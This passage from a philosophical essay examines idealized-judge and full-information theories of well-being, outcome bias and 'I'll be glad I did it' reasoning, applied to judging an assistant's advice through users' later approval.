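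If both claims are true, it is hard to see how the judge could prepare. One possibility is that the judge lives each life in turn and remembers them all. If the judge lives the years abroad first, the memories of a bigger city will make the streets at home seem either restful or small. The user who stays at home has never lived anywhere else and takes the town for granted. Reversing the order would instead change how the judge experiences the years abroad. The blogger gwern, who reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step in *Against utilitarianism*, separates the case where the judge lives the same life as the original person from the case where the judge lives a different one. A judge who remembers other lives might make different choices at home, and would then be experiencing a life other than the user's. Even if the judge makes all the same choices, the memories change what it is like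 to make them.

Sobel therefore turns to what he considers the most plausible arrangement, the amnesia model. The judge lives each life in turn, forgetting it completely before starting the next. After the last one, all the memories return and the judge compares the lives. This removes the effects of order. But suddenly remembering a life from a new point of view may be very unlike living it. A judge who recalls at once being content at home and everything that happened abroad may see the contentment as timidity, though it did not feel that way at the time. Sobel also suspects that the process might drive the judge insane. Stipulating that the judge stays sane may not help, because anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them might go mad.

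Two more of his objections would remain even if this worked. First, a person's outlook changes with age, so the fully informed versions of them at 30 and at 60 may give conflicting advice. Picking one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to weigh their preferences against each other. Second, a judge used to perfect knowledge and ability might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. The judge could conclude that the person would be better off dead, simply because they know and can do so much less than the judge.

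One way to resist is to deny that a judge needs the experience. According to gwern, Anton Tupa argues in a 2006 dissertation that a judge could assess a life without adopting its point of view, using knowledge that can be put into statements. In a comment on Muehlhauser and crazy88's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argues that experience can even make someone a worse judge. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, and he does not want that future conviction to count as a reason for giving him heroin. He would prefer that a model of each life be judged by his present values, which raises the separate question of which values to use when a person's values change.

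The heroin case shows that first-hand acquaintance is not sufficient for good judgment, but it doesn't show that acquaintance is never necessary. Sobel's 2009 paper gives the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it. No plausible list of statements about pineapple could replace what they would learn from tasting a slice. Neither side has settled how much of a life is like the taste of pineapple. For the move abroad, the hours and the salary are easy to describe, but loneliness in a second language probably isn't.

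Another way to resist is to allow the judge some mistakes. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis that gwern summarizes, has the judge compare lives two at a time, with a points system to break ties. He asks only for a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise, like the ones we make when we compare flavors of ice cream. Gwern adds that requiring a judge who never errs would rule out too much. If we treat people and their lives as computer programs, then by Rice's theorem no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. Being a good life is surely such a property, so no judge could evaluate every conceivable life. But the same reasoning would rule out every moral theory, including those that make no use of informed judges, so the sensible response is to give up the demand for infallibility.

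Muehlhauser and crazy88 use this freedom to answer the worry about conflicting voices. Their interest is in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. For a single person, they suggest simulating several informed versions, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade like a parliament. They offer this as a way of finding out what is good for someone, not as a definition of it, so it can be useful without always being right. They concede that no member of the parliament has lived all the lives at issue, and that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament could be mad. One reader asks why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept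 it as the final answer to conflicts between persons.

Yudkowsky suggests that people fear an exalted judge would wish us dead because they assume it would feel losses as humans do. Experiments find that people feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. A judge who rated experiences without comparing them to its own position would not see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. That seems right, though such a judge already differs from the person it is supposed to represent.

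The amnesia model doesn't apply to actual users, who don't forget and recover memories on that scale, but the claim that started the argument does. If some lives can only be evaluated from the inside, then the user who went abroad is not in a position to say that going was better than staying, though they can speak well to what the years abroad were like and whether the assistant prepared them for the loneliness. A developer who collects later verdicts should therefore trust answers to "What should the assistant have told you about this life?" more than answers to "Did you choose the better life?" The conflict between ages also applies to actual users. The user may approve after one year, disapprove after four and approve again after ten, and the criterion gives no way to decide which year counts.

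### One person with every point of view

Suppose the judge could somehow acquire all the experiences. Connie Rosati, in a 1995 paper, doubts that anybody would be left to weigh them. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts explaining her argument with ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream leaves you with the same tastes you would have had if you had chosen peach, so the same person can try both and compare. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, however, is choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normally, only a person of a certain sort can fully appreciate either life. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that no independent personality remained to prefer one of them.

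The job offer has some of this structure. Only someone who has come to care about independence can fully enjoy arriving alone in a city where nobody knows them, and the pleasure of sitting down with the same eight people every Sunday likewise depends on having come to care about that. An advisor who keeps the user's own character will therefore miss part of what is good in at least one of these lives. If the advisor instead takes on the character each life requires, they have no settled character from which to compare the two lives, and it is unclear why we should call this advisor the user.

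Rosati also objects that the user may have no reason to care what such an advisor wants. This objection concerns the judge's authority and would need an answer even if the judge were possible.

Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems, not that the advisor is impossible. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information account by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates them. Someone who wishes they were more attentive to others can already choose on the basis of that wish, even if they aren't attentive yet. Beaulieu also argues, in gwern's summary, that a good enough memory could let a judge appreciate points of view that differ from one another. People who have left a religion offer some support for this, since they can often explain very well what was good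 about belonging to it even though they no longer feel drawn to it. Rosati would dispute that this counts as full appreciation, and the people who stayed would probably agree with her.

Railton suggests, more radically, that we could in principle do without the advisor, because facts about a person are what make something good for that person. If we had a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, we could work out a person's interests from the theory and those facts. On this view, the impossibility of the advisor would be a defect only in the illustration of the account. But nobody has such a theory. In the cases that trouble Rosati, it would also have to derive from the user's present makeup which of two rather different people they had better become, and it is far from obvious that their makeup contains an answer.

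A real user escapes this objection almost entirely because they judge from a single personality, without the neutrality that Rosati thinks nobody could have. The user who went abroad, for example, judges the Sunday table with the tastes of someone who left it. Rosati's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that the judge is impartial between the branches, though not that there is a judge.

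### Settling for less than everything

Several of these replies do not require *full* information. Mark Murphy, whom gwern quotes, remarked in 1999 that a theory with a weaker information requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account in which the judge knows everything the judge is capable of knowing. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available.

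In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Don Loeb largely agrees with Sobel, but according to gwern he puts more weight on practical obstacles. It could take lifetimes to learn enough, and the verdict could keep changing as more information came in. But Loeb writes that limiting the judge to the science of the person's own day would give "an implausibly relativized account of individual good". Brandt's test is open to this objection because it uses available information. If Lonnie had traveled before anyone understood dehydration, a judge limited to the knowledge of the time might have approved of the milk, even though it would have made him just as ill.

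Notes for a philosophy course from MIT OpenCourseWare present Loeb's challenge as a conflict between two principles. One is that how things go for you depends substantially on what you desire, and the other is that it depends substantially on how well informed you are. Loeb claims that full-information accounts can't accommodate both. The conflict arises because every addition to the judge's knowledge may take the judge's desires further from yours, and your desires were the reason for consulting a version of you.

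Gwern answers that Loeb and Sobel both mistake human limits for limits on any judge. A sufficiently powerful mind would not need lifetimes to learn about a life. Loeb appeals to the laws of psychology, but gwern regards human psychology as only one of many kinds that the laws of physics allow. This answer makes the judge possible by making it less human, so it works better for someone designing a powerful AI than for someone who wants to know what the user would think.

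A more modest way to cope with limited information is to rely on other people's reports. The user who went abroad can talk to a former colleague who turned down a similar post, or to a brother who stayed in the town. Their reports are quite reliable about facts such as whether the old employer is still in business and who got the promotion. They are less reliable about what staying would have been like for this user, since the brother is describing his own life and has his own reasons for thinking well of it. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments count against treating these reports as full acquaintance, but they don't show that the user learns nothing from them. A user who has asked around has a better claim to judge than one who has only imagined what staying would have been like.

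How much the judge needs to know depends on the decision. Lonnie needs only one fact. The customer who bought the more expensive dishwasher needed to hear about the cheaper one, and that fact is easy to supply even though it concerns the option they didn't choose. For the move abroad, a reasonable aim is to know enough that further facts would be unlikely to reverse the verdict. Users can know much less than that and still be worth asking, and they have an advantage over any idealized judge because a developer can actually ask them. Sobel reports the common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized agent would want.

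Loeb's point about changing verdicts does apply to such a user. They may approve more of the advice to leave when they learn, in their third year abroad, that their old firm has collapsed, then approve less two years later when they learn that a rival hired the whole team at twice the pay. A researcher can handle this by recording what the user knew at the time of each verdict. But if the verdict is the standard of right action, these discoveries cause the same problem as a user's faulty memory of the conversation.

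## Why an idealized judge's verdict should count

Suppose the idealized judge is possible after all. This version of the user knows what life would be like both at home and in the job abroad, and recommends going. The actual user, who is inclined to stay, can still ask why they should defer. Rosati raised this objection too, and giving the judge more information doesn't answer it. The natural reply is that the judge knows better, but whether that gives the user a reason to defer depends on what the judge knows better about.

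### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch challenged subjectivists to answer this question. Subjectivists hold that a person's attitudes, such as desires, make things good for that person. Most of them idealize, meaning they replace the person's actual attitudes with those the person would have under improved conditions.

Enoch's comparison, which Sobel quotes, is with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading made it that time, a fresh battery would be pointless, since any reading would be correct. The argument runs roughly as follows:

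1. Improving a judge makes sense when the judge has to find out something that doesn't depend on the verdict.
2. For a subjectivist who idealizes, what is good for the user does depend on the verdict.
3. So this subjectivist can't defend the improvements by saying that they help the judge find out what is good for the user.
4. The subjectivist therefore owes some other reason for consulting the improved judge and not the actual user.

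One possible reason to count an idealized judge's verdict is that idealizing gives better answers. Sobel's example is a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. If her actual desires settled the matter, the marriage would be good for her. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealizing gets such cases right. He replies that many theories could be built to give the right answers, so a theory needs something more in its favor. He also argues that adding a condition only to remove counterexamples is ad hoc.

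David Lewis had suggested another reason for idealizing, that it matches what we already do. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our reaction more afterwards. Enoch thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is something to find out, and we treat our desires as evidence of it, as we treat a watch as evidence of the time.

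He makes one exception, for subjectivists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value while keeping what they can of it, because they are in a better position to defend idealizing. This exception is large, since Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories as revisions of this kind, as Sobel points out.

### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel himself replies that a desire based on a mistake is, in a sense, not for the option as it really is. Suppose the user wants to go abroad because they picture evenings by the harbor, but the job would keep them in an office park until nine. They want something the job doesn't offer. Once they have accurate information, which for Sobel includes an accurate sense of what the experience would be like, they can respond to the real option, and their desires can settle whether it is good for them. The judge still has something to find out,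 as step 1 requires, but it is what life abroad would be like rather than a further fact about what is good.

Sobel compares idealizing a judge to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the person's palate between flavors, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavor. They can do this without any idea of which flavor should win. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to support what they already believed would be unlikely to choose a judge whose opinions are so hard to discover.

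Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* opens by observing that philosophers of this kind rarely count all our actual responses and instead privilege some of them. His 2005 paper suggests how he could press this against Sobel. Donald Hubin had proposed to count only what people actually want for its own sake. On Hubin's view, someone's disappointment at getting what they asked for is a sign that they never wanted it for itself. Enoch asked why some desires should count and others not, and the question applies equally to Sobel. The wish for evenings by the harbor is a real desire of the actual user, so why should it not count just because it rests on a mistake? If the answer is that accurate desires are better guides to what is good, then they matter as an accurate watch does, because they track something independent of them. If it is that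 accurate desires are more truly desires for their objects, Enoch can agree and ask why that gives them authority.

Sobel has a good answer when the user is mistaken about what is on offer, because sending this user to the office park doesn't give them what they wanted. But he also counts desires that information creates, and there his position is weaker. A user who has never cared about independence might start to want it after learning vividly what it is like. Since this is a new desire rather than a correction of an existing one, the user can reasonably ask why it should outrank the old ones. The pineapple case hardly raises this question, because almost everyone already wants to enjoy their food.

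His reply also justifies less idealization than many theories use. He accepts that this rationale supports an idealization only to the extent that it can be relied on to give the judge an accurate understanding of the options. The rationale therefore supports giving the judge facts and experience, but it doesn't obviously support making the judge cleverer, calmer or kinder than the user, except where those changes help the judge see the options clearly.

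Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks that both critics and defenders have overlooked the different roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. He argues that subjectivism's central commitment calls for idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. One role other than Sobel's could be to clarify the user's own attitudes. Suppose the user describes the job as a vocation on Monday and as an escape on Friday. More facts about the job may not help, because the user's view of it is unclear. A subjectivist has a reason to want that view clarified even without appealing to independent value, because if the user's attitudes make things good, the user needs to have definite attitudes. This could answer Enoch, provided that whoever clarifies the view doesn't have to choose between Monday's description and Friday's for the user.

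### Advice from a stranger

Subjectivism is appealing partly because it keeps a person's good connected to the person. Railton wanted to avoid any account of someone's good that would be "intolerably alienating". Enoch argues that this thought favors actual desires, because a person's good must suit or engage the actual person, not an improved advisor.

Suppose the user's improved self has thought about the job offer for several centuries. It advises the user to move to a hut and spend the rest of their life sorting pebbles by a principle it can't explain to them. It has considered the user's parents and career and concluded that neither matters much. The user recognizes none of their own concerns in this advice. Although the improved self developed from the user, the user so far has no more reason to obey it than to obey an equally confident stranger.

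In a more extreme version, Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) imagines Carlsmith himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute things that no human has concepts for. It warily compares the result to happiness, but thinks the result probably isn't conscious. It warns that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this self has seen something precious that he is missing or has become an alien with human origins.

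Sobel thinks more ordinary improvements don't alienate anyone. If you would love butter pecan ice cream but have never tried it, you won't feel estranged from the pleasure of eating it. Travelers ask locals where to eat without feeling threatened by the desires the answers will give them. Sobel also points out that people can feel alienated from desires they actually have, such as a craving they wish they could lose. A theory that gave every actual desire equal authority would tie a person's good to those desires too.

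He is right about the ice cream, because a spoonful is enough to connect the improved judge's opinion to the tastes the person already has. The user can't try the pebbles in the same way, because they would have to become someone very different to see the appeal. Rosati would separate the two cases by counting the desires a person would have under conditions that the person accepts as authoritative when sober and aware. The user might trust the self who had spent a month in the foreign city but not the one who had spent centuries in thought. Sobel doesn't accept this proposal, though he thinks it protects against alienation better than Enoch's reliance on actual desires. The proposal's obvious weakness is that people can misjudge whose judgment to trust.

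*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) describes the same problem in terms of distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain the improved self's wishes to the actual person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the point became obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. The clear fluids that Lonnie-Plus recommends are a short distance away, and the pebbles are a very long one. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting such wishes and too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good.

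Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should give our distant selves more power to forbid than to recommend. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. He soon came to regard the detailed rules as guesses that the AI shouldn't start out with. The asymmetry is still a sensible precaution, since an unexplained warning usually leaves a person with more options than an unexplained command. But it is justified only if the distant self's opinion is worth something, which the user with the pebbles doubts.

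### Many improved selves

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were," and had grown up further together. He introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky lists several ways to explain why giving Fred box A doesn't help him: Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen B, he wanted the box with the diamond, and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

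The second of these is later approval, and for Fred it agrees with all the others, because he lacks only one fact. With the job offer, different improvements can lead to different choices. If the user knew more, they might favor going, because the post turns out to be secure. But if they have always wanted to be a more attentive son or daughter, becoming more like the person they wish they were might lead them to favor staying.

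Yudkowsky anticipates some of this. He uses "spread" for cases where someone's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they conflict, as when a person would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. He also accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he says the AI should act only on the coherent parts of people's extrapolated wishes and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise limits CEV to what most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably agree in wanting. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips.

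That remedy works less well for a single person with a deadline. The user's improved selves may agree that the user should read the contract and stay on good terms with the old employer. But if the offer expires on Friday, the user can't keep both options open, and the selves may disagree about the only question the user asked.

Carlsmith explains why better engineering wouldn't obviously remove the disagreement. If a robot's goal of making paperclips were written into one part of its program, we could make the robot much more intelligent and then check that the goal was still there. People's values aren't written down in any such place. An idealization is meant to turn a person's jumble of feelings, habits and principles into a definite set of values, so we have no earlier definite set to check the result against.

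His example is an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn them into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic. Should the altruist's fully informed self have read it? The altruist sees this change as brainwashing, but would see it as an insight after reading the novel.

The order in which the user's improved self learns things could also matter. Suppose this advisor has to absorb both the memoirs of an engineer who left home at twenty and never regretted it, and the experience of nursing a dying parent. An advisor who starts with the memoirs may see the nursing as an interruption to a life, while one who starts with the nursing may find the engineer cold. They would end up with the same information but might still give the user opposite advice. Railton's hope of reaching Lonnie-Plus by small steps depended on the order not making this kind of difference.

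Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure, and none of them does all that a subjectivist needs.

One way to idealize the judge is to give a person's improved self complete information and nothing else, so that the facts determine the verdict. But subjectivists often hold that facts alone can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If they're right, the improved self still has to decide, for instance, how far to trust a simple principle that conflicts with a strong intuition.

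Another option is to use whichever procedure for reflection the person favors. But they may be as torn about procedures as about other things, or may favor one that preserves their present ignorance. It is also unclear why a wish about how to reflect should take priority over a wish about how to live.

The last option is to use the procedure that the person would favor after idealization, which is circular. Accepting any procedure that people endorse after undergoing it would end the circularity but let in far too many procedures, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could be grateful for the brainwashing. Yudkowsky recognizes the circularity and proposes to start with more knowledge and faster thought, and only then ask what counts as wisdom. This gives the process a definite starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that people who start there will reach the same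 conclusions.

In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that idealizing produces too many ideal selves to give an actual person determinate advice. He thinks subjectivists can solve the problem by assessing the selves' recommendations from a single perspective. That perspective, rather than the ideal selves, then determines the advice, and a subjectivist has to explain why it has authority.

### If no procedure is privileged

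Carlsmith doesn't conclude that every choice is equally good. Different idealization procedures may converge, or at least agree about a good deal. He doubts, for example, that any plausible improved version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks. A person who did so would be making a mistake by the standards of every self they might reasonably consult. Where the improved selves disagree, Carlsmith treats them as candidate advisors, and the person must choose which, if any, to listen to. One of his friends worried that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, because a fact about what the friend would value under certain conditions doesn't bind him.

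This removes the alienation, but if no further standard guides the choice of advisor, choosing one starts to look like picking at random. Carlsmith thinks the two differ but admits that he hasn't worked out how.

One reader of the essay adds that how much a person should defer to their improved self depends on how settled their values are. Someone with no firm views has little to lose by trusting a long process of reflection, but a person with strong convictions could lose what they care about most to a rather arbitrary procedure. If a user has been certain for twenty years that they want to live near their parents, an assistant would need a better reason to favor the improved self's opinion than if the user couldn't decide.

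### Evidence or constitution

Later approval also relies on a modestly improved judge, the same user with some extra years and the knowledge those years brought. A developer who collects verdicts has to choose the conditions for judging, even though time may seem to supply them. These include whether to ask after six months or five years, whether to remind the user what the assistant said, and whether to mention that the old employer has since doubled everyone's pay. Enoch's challenge applies to each of these choices, and the answer to it depends on how later approval relates to what is good for the user.

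An idealized judge's verdict might count because it is evidence of what is good for the user. Improving the conditions of judgment then makes sense because it makes the evidence more reliable. For instance, the developer can wait for the novelty to wear off before asking the user. But the target is now the user's good rather than their approval, and without a rough idea of what that good is, the developer can't tell which changes improve the evidence. A user who is delighted with a move while their health collapses may be wrong about how well it has gone for them. The criterion then no longer leaves the final judgment to the user, which was much of its appeal.

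Alternatively, the user's later approval might be what makes something good for them. Better conditions for judging then couldn't help the user recognize what was good, because there would be no fact about it apart from the approval. The developer would need some other reason to ask in the fifth year rather than the first.

Sobel's argument offers a partial defense. Later verdicts would have authority because the user now understands what they chose, and only to the extent that they do. That supports asking the customer about the television after they have unpacked it, but not waiting ten years instead of two to ask about the move if the extra eight mainly change the user and teach them little more about it. Nor does the argument favor hindsight over foresight, since if a trial month abroad could give the user the same understanding before they signed the contract, their judgment at the end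 of that month would have just as good a claim to count.

A developer could also answer differently for different questions. How much the user enjoys the food abroad is close to a matter of taste, so their informed liking plausibly settles how good the food is for them. Their approval can't settle whether the assistant underestimated their tax bill. Most of what the user wants to know about the move falls between these two cases, and asking only whether they approve of the advice doesn't separate these kinds of question.

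## Being glad afterwards and having been well advised

Suppose the user took the job abroad on the assistant's recommendation, and five years later has married there and has a daughter. When a researcher asks about the recommendation, the user says they are very glad of it. They know how the job turned out, remember the conversation correctly and are sincere. The advice could still have been bad. The user loves two people who would not otherwise be in their life, which gives them reason to be glad of the move however badly the assistant reasoned. Or the assistant may have recommended a reckless gamble that happened to turn out well.

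### "I'll be glad I did it"

Elizabeth Harman (2009) asks in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* when a person can infer from "I'll be glad I did it" that they should do it. The inference often works. One evening Harman was choosing between working on a paper and going to a movie. She realized she would be glad the next day if she worked, and took this as a sign that she should work.

The same reasoning seems much weaker in other cases. The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, have to decide whether he should get a cochlear implant, a device that helps many deaf people perceive speech. They have deaf friends who value the lives and characters that deafness helped give them. The parents can predict that without the implant Stevie will grow into someone like that, that they will love him as he is, and that they will be glad they declined. A girl of fourteen who is thinking of having a child can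 likewise predict that she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Harman thinks the parents should choose the implant and the girl should wait, so the inference must be flawed.

She sets aside the easy failures, such as a drug that would ruin someone's judgment and leave them delighted to have taken it. The parents and the girl would be well informed, and it would be reasonable for them to be glad. Harman spells out their reasoning in roughly these steps:

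1. If I do this, I will later be glad of it, and my gladness will be reasonable and won't rest on misleading evidence.
2. If I will reasonably prefer something later, when I know at least as much and judge at least as well as I do now, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to do this.
4. So I should do it.

Harman rejects step 2, which seems plausible because a similar principle may hold for beliefs. If you know that better evidence will convince you tomorrow that a painting is a forgery, you should arguably believe it today. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about the painting stays the same while you learn more. But what someone can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, and that changes. At twenty, the mother prefers that her child exists out of love for him, a reason she didn't have at fourteen, when she had no child to love.

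The mother can see her situation quite clearly and still prefer that this child exists. A defender of step 2 could say that love has clouded her judgment and that her later preference is unreasonable. But she can hold that preference while accepting that, if she had waited, she would have had a better education, and would have loved a later child as much and looked after that child better. Derek Parfit briefly discussed a teenage mother in 1984 and also thought it reasonable for her not to regret her decision.

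Harman draws a stronger conclusion from Stevie's case. The girl's decision was at least better in one respect, since her child would not have existed otherwise. Stevie would have existed either way, and Harman believes that the implant would have been better for him and for everyone else concerned. If she is right, his parents can reasonably prefer an outcome that was worse in every way they should care about, so even someone who is informed, reasonable and sincerely glad about a choice can have chosen wrongly.

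People can also be attached to who they have become. Harman describes someone considering the Army Reserves in peacetime. They now like their habit of challenging authority and don't mind being a little lazy, but they know the army would make them tougher and more respectful, and that they would come to value the change. The user who moved abroad may similarly be unable to identify with the person they would have become at home. This makes it reasonable for them to be glad they left, but it doesn't show that leaving was better.

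The philosopher Philip Pettit objected to Harman that her cases refute step 2 only where love is involved. She answers that once the general principle has failed, nobody has a reason to believe a narrower version. This dismisses the narrower version a little too quickly, because it could explain why the reasoning about the paper works. But Harman explains that case differently. She says that working on the paper really was the better option, which is both why she is glad she did it and why she should do it. On this account, gladness is usually a reliable sign of a good choice, but not when it comes from an attachment that the choice itself created.

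One way to interpret later verdicts is to ask people why they judge their lives as they do, as Harman (2015) recommends in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. If a parent's main reason is that otherwise they would not have had this child, their verdict is little evidence about whether having a child was the better choice. If they weigh what they gained against what they gave up and what the alternative offered, they may well know whether it was. A researcher could ask the user abroad whether they would recommend the same move to someone in the position they were in five years ago. That person doesn't have the daughter, so the user would need another reason to recommend it.

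### What we can't regret

R. Jay Wallace's *Précis of The View from Here* (2016) summarizes a book-length account of why such gladness is hard to give up. He uses "all-in regret" for a preference, all things considered, that something in the past had gone otherwise, and "affirmation" for the opposite preference, so nobody can hold both towards the same thing at once. Wallace argues that someone who affirms a person they love is committed to affirming whatever had to happen for that person to exist. Suppose the user would have stayed at home and never had the daughter if the assistant had not misread the employment contract. On his view, the user can't wholeheartedly wish that the assistant had read it more carefully.

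Wallace insists that being unable to regret an earlier act doesn't justify it. Thomas Nagel illustrates the point in his review of *The View from Here* (2014) in the London Review of Books. A friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, so you miss your flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone. You can't regret that your friend let you down, but he should still have kept his promise.

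Bernard Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family for the South Seas and produces the work that gives his life meaning. Williams thought this success justified the decision, at least for the painter himself, though his family could still complain. If he is right, success could also make advice right after the fact, and a later verdict on the advice could reflect that. Wallace denies that later success can justify a decision retroactively. He thinks the painter should feel deeply ambivalent, because his family's claims on him are as strong as they were when he left.

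According to Wallace, our attachments may even commit us to affirming wars and atrocities without which the people we love would never have been born. Nagel finds this extravagant and suggests "a statute of limitations" on how far back affirmation reaches. But advice from five years ago would fall within any reasonable limit, so Nagel's doubt doesn't make the user's verdict more reliable. Nagel also describes a man who lost his true love and built a good life with someone else. The man may value that life and still always wish he had married the woman he lost, so attachment doesn't always prevent regret. If a user with a happy family abroad nevertheless says the assistant should have told them to stay, that is probably better evidence about the advice than their gladness would have been.

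### "You'll be glad I did it"

An assistant has to predict someone else's gladness, as parents do when they make a child take piano lessons. In *Transforming Others*, Dana Howard (2015) considers a principle for this second-person version: it is morally permissible for me to treat you in some way if I can predict that you will be glad I did, and that you will be reasonable and adequately informed when you are. This principle is weaker than the conclusion Harman examined, because an act can be permissible without being the best one available.

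The principle has some appeal because it makes parents answer to the child's own future attitudes when people disagree about what is good for the child. Parents can also apply it without being able to imagine the life in question. Hearing parents, for example, can ask deaf adults how they feel about their own parents' decisions. Similarly, an assistant has never lived abroad but could draw on the reports of many people who have.

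Howard's main counterexample is a story the journalist A. J. Liebling told about an old clown from the Fratellini family. The clown blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, especially if he felt the same about his own upbringing, but that obviously didn't make breaking the boy's legs permissible.

Harman would say that the clown's gladness is unreliable because he can't identify with the person he would otherwise have become. Howard thinks this rules out too much, since piano lessons and camping trips also shape what children come to value. In her view the mistake is to consider the attitude that would follow from only one course of action. Later attitudes can help to justify a decision only when we consider those in all the relevant possible futures. She therefore compares the person's attitude on each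 branch:

| Decision | Attitude if they do it | Attitude if they don't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the paper | Glad | Not glad | Work on it |
| Break the son's legs | Glad, but perhaps only from making the best of fewer options | Reasonably glad | Don't break them |
| Decline the implant | Reasonably glad | Reasonably glad | Undecided |
| Send a bored boy to school | Wishes he had stayed home | Wishes he had gone | Undecided |

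Howard asks only whether the person would approve on each branch, and whether that approval would be reasonable. She doesn't ask on which branch they would be more glad, because the decision also changes the values by which they would judge. She doesn't treat approval on both branches as permission to do either. In Stevie's case, it means the parents have to decide on other grounds. Howard doubts that being deaf is worse than being hearing, and she points out that many Deaf people reject Harman's description of the implant as a cure, but her argument doesn't depend on settling that dispute.

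The two philosophers also disagree about ordinary cases. Harman treats predicted gladness as a good reason unless something defeats it, while Howard holds that predicted gladness about one option is not by itself a reason to choose it. Suppose the alternative to working on the paper is catching up with an old friend. You would be glad of either, and neither would change you much, so learning that you would be glad to have worked doesn't help you choose. Howard seems right. The original example is persuasive because we assume that Harman would have regretted the movie.

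Even if a person would be glad on one branch and regretful on the other, that may not settle which choice was right. Harman asks, but leaves open, whether a good choice could leave someone with a reasonable aversion to what they did, just as a bad choice can leave them with a reasonable attachment. If such aversions exist, a person could reasonably regret the right choice and be glad of the wrong one. Howard replies that neither reaction is especially misleading once we compare the branches properly.

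A developer who collects later verdicts gets each user's verdict only on the choice that user made. To apply Howard's test to the job offer, the developer would also need to ask similar users who stayed at home. If nearly everyone in both groups is glad of their choice, a 95% approval rate among those who left doesn't show that the assistant was right to recommend leaving. The test is also more demanding for an assistant than for a parent. Howard writes about people who already have authority to decide for someone else, which an assistant advising an adult usually doesn't have.

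### Good advice that ends badly

In another of Howard's examples, a parent gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and, by luck, quadruples it. The child can be happy about the money without thinking that the parent decided well. Similarly, a user whose new employer soon collapsed could be unhappy about the outcome and still think the advice was sound.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on whether people judge the same decision differently depending on how it turned out. The first used 20 students and 15 short medical cases. In one case, a man of 55 had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated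 the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Each student saw both versions, well separated in the list, and many said that they had repeated their earlier rating. Across all matching pairs, students rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and higher after a failure 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

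A bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. To rule this out more firmly, Baron and Hershey used gambles with known odds. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, their ratings also depended on how the gamble would have turned out, averaging 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

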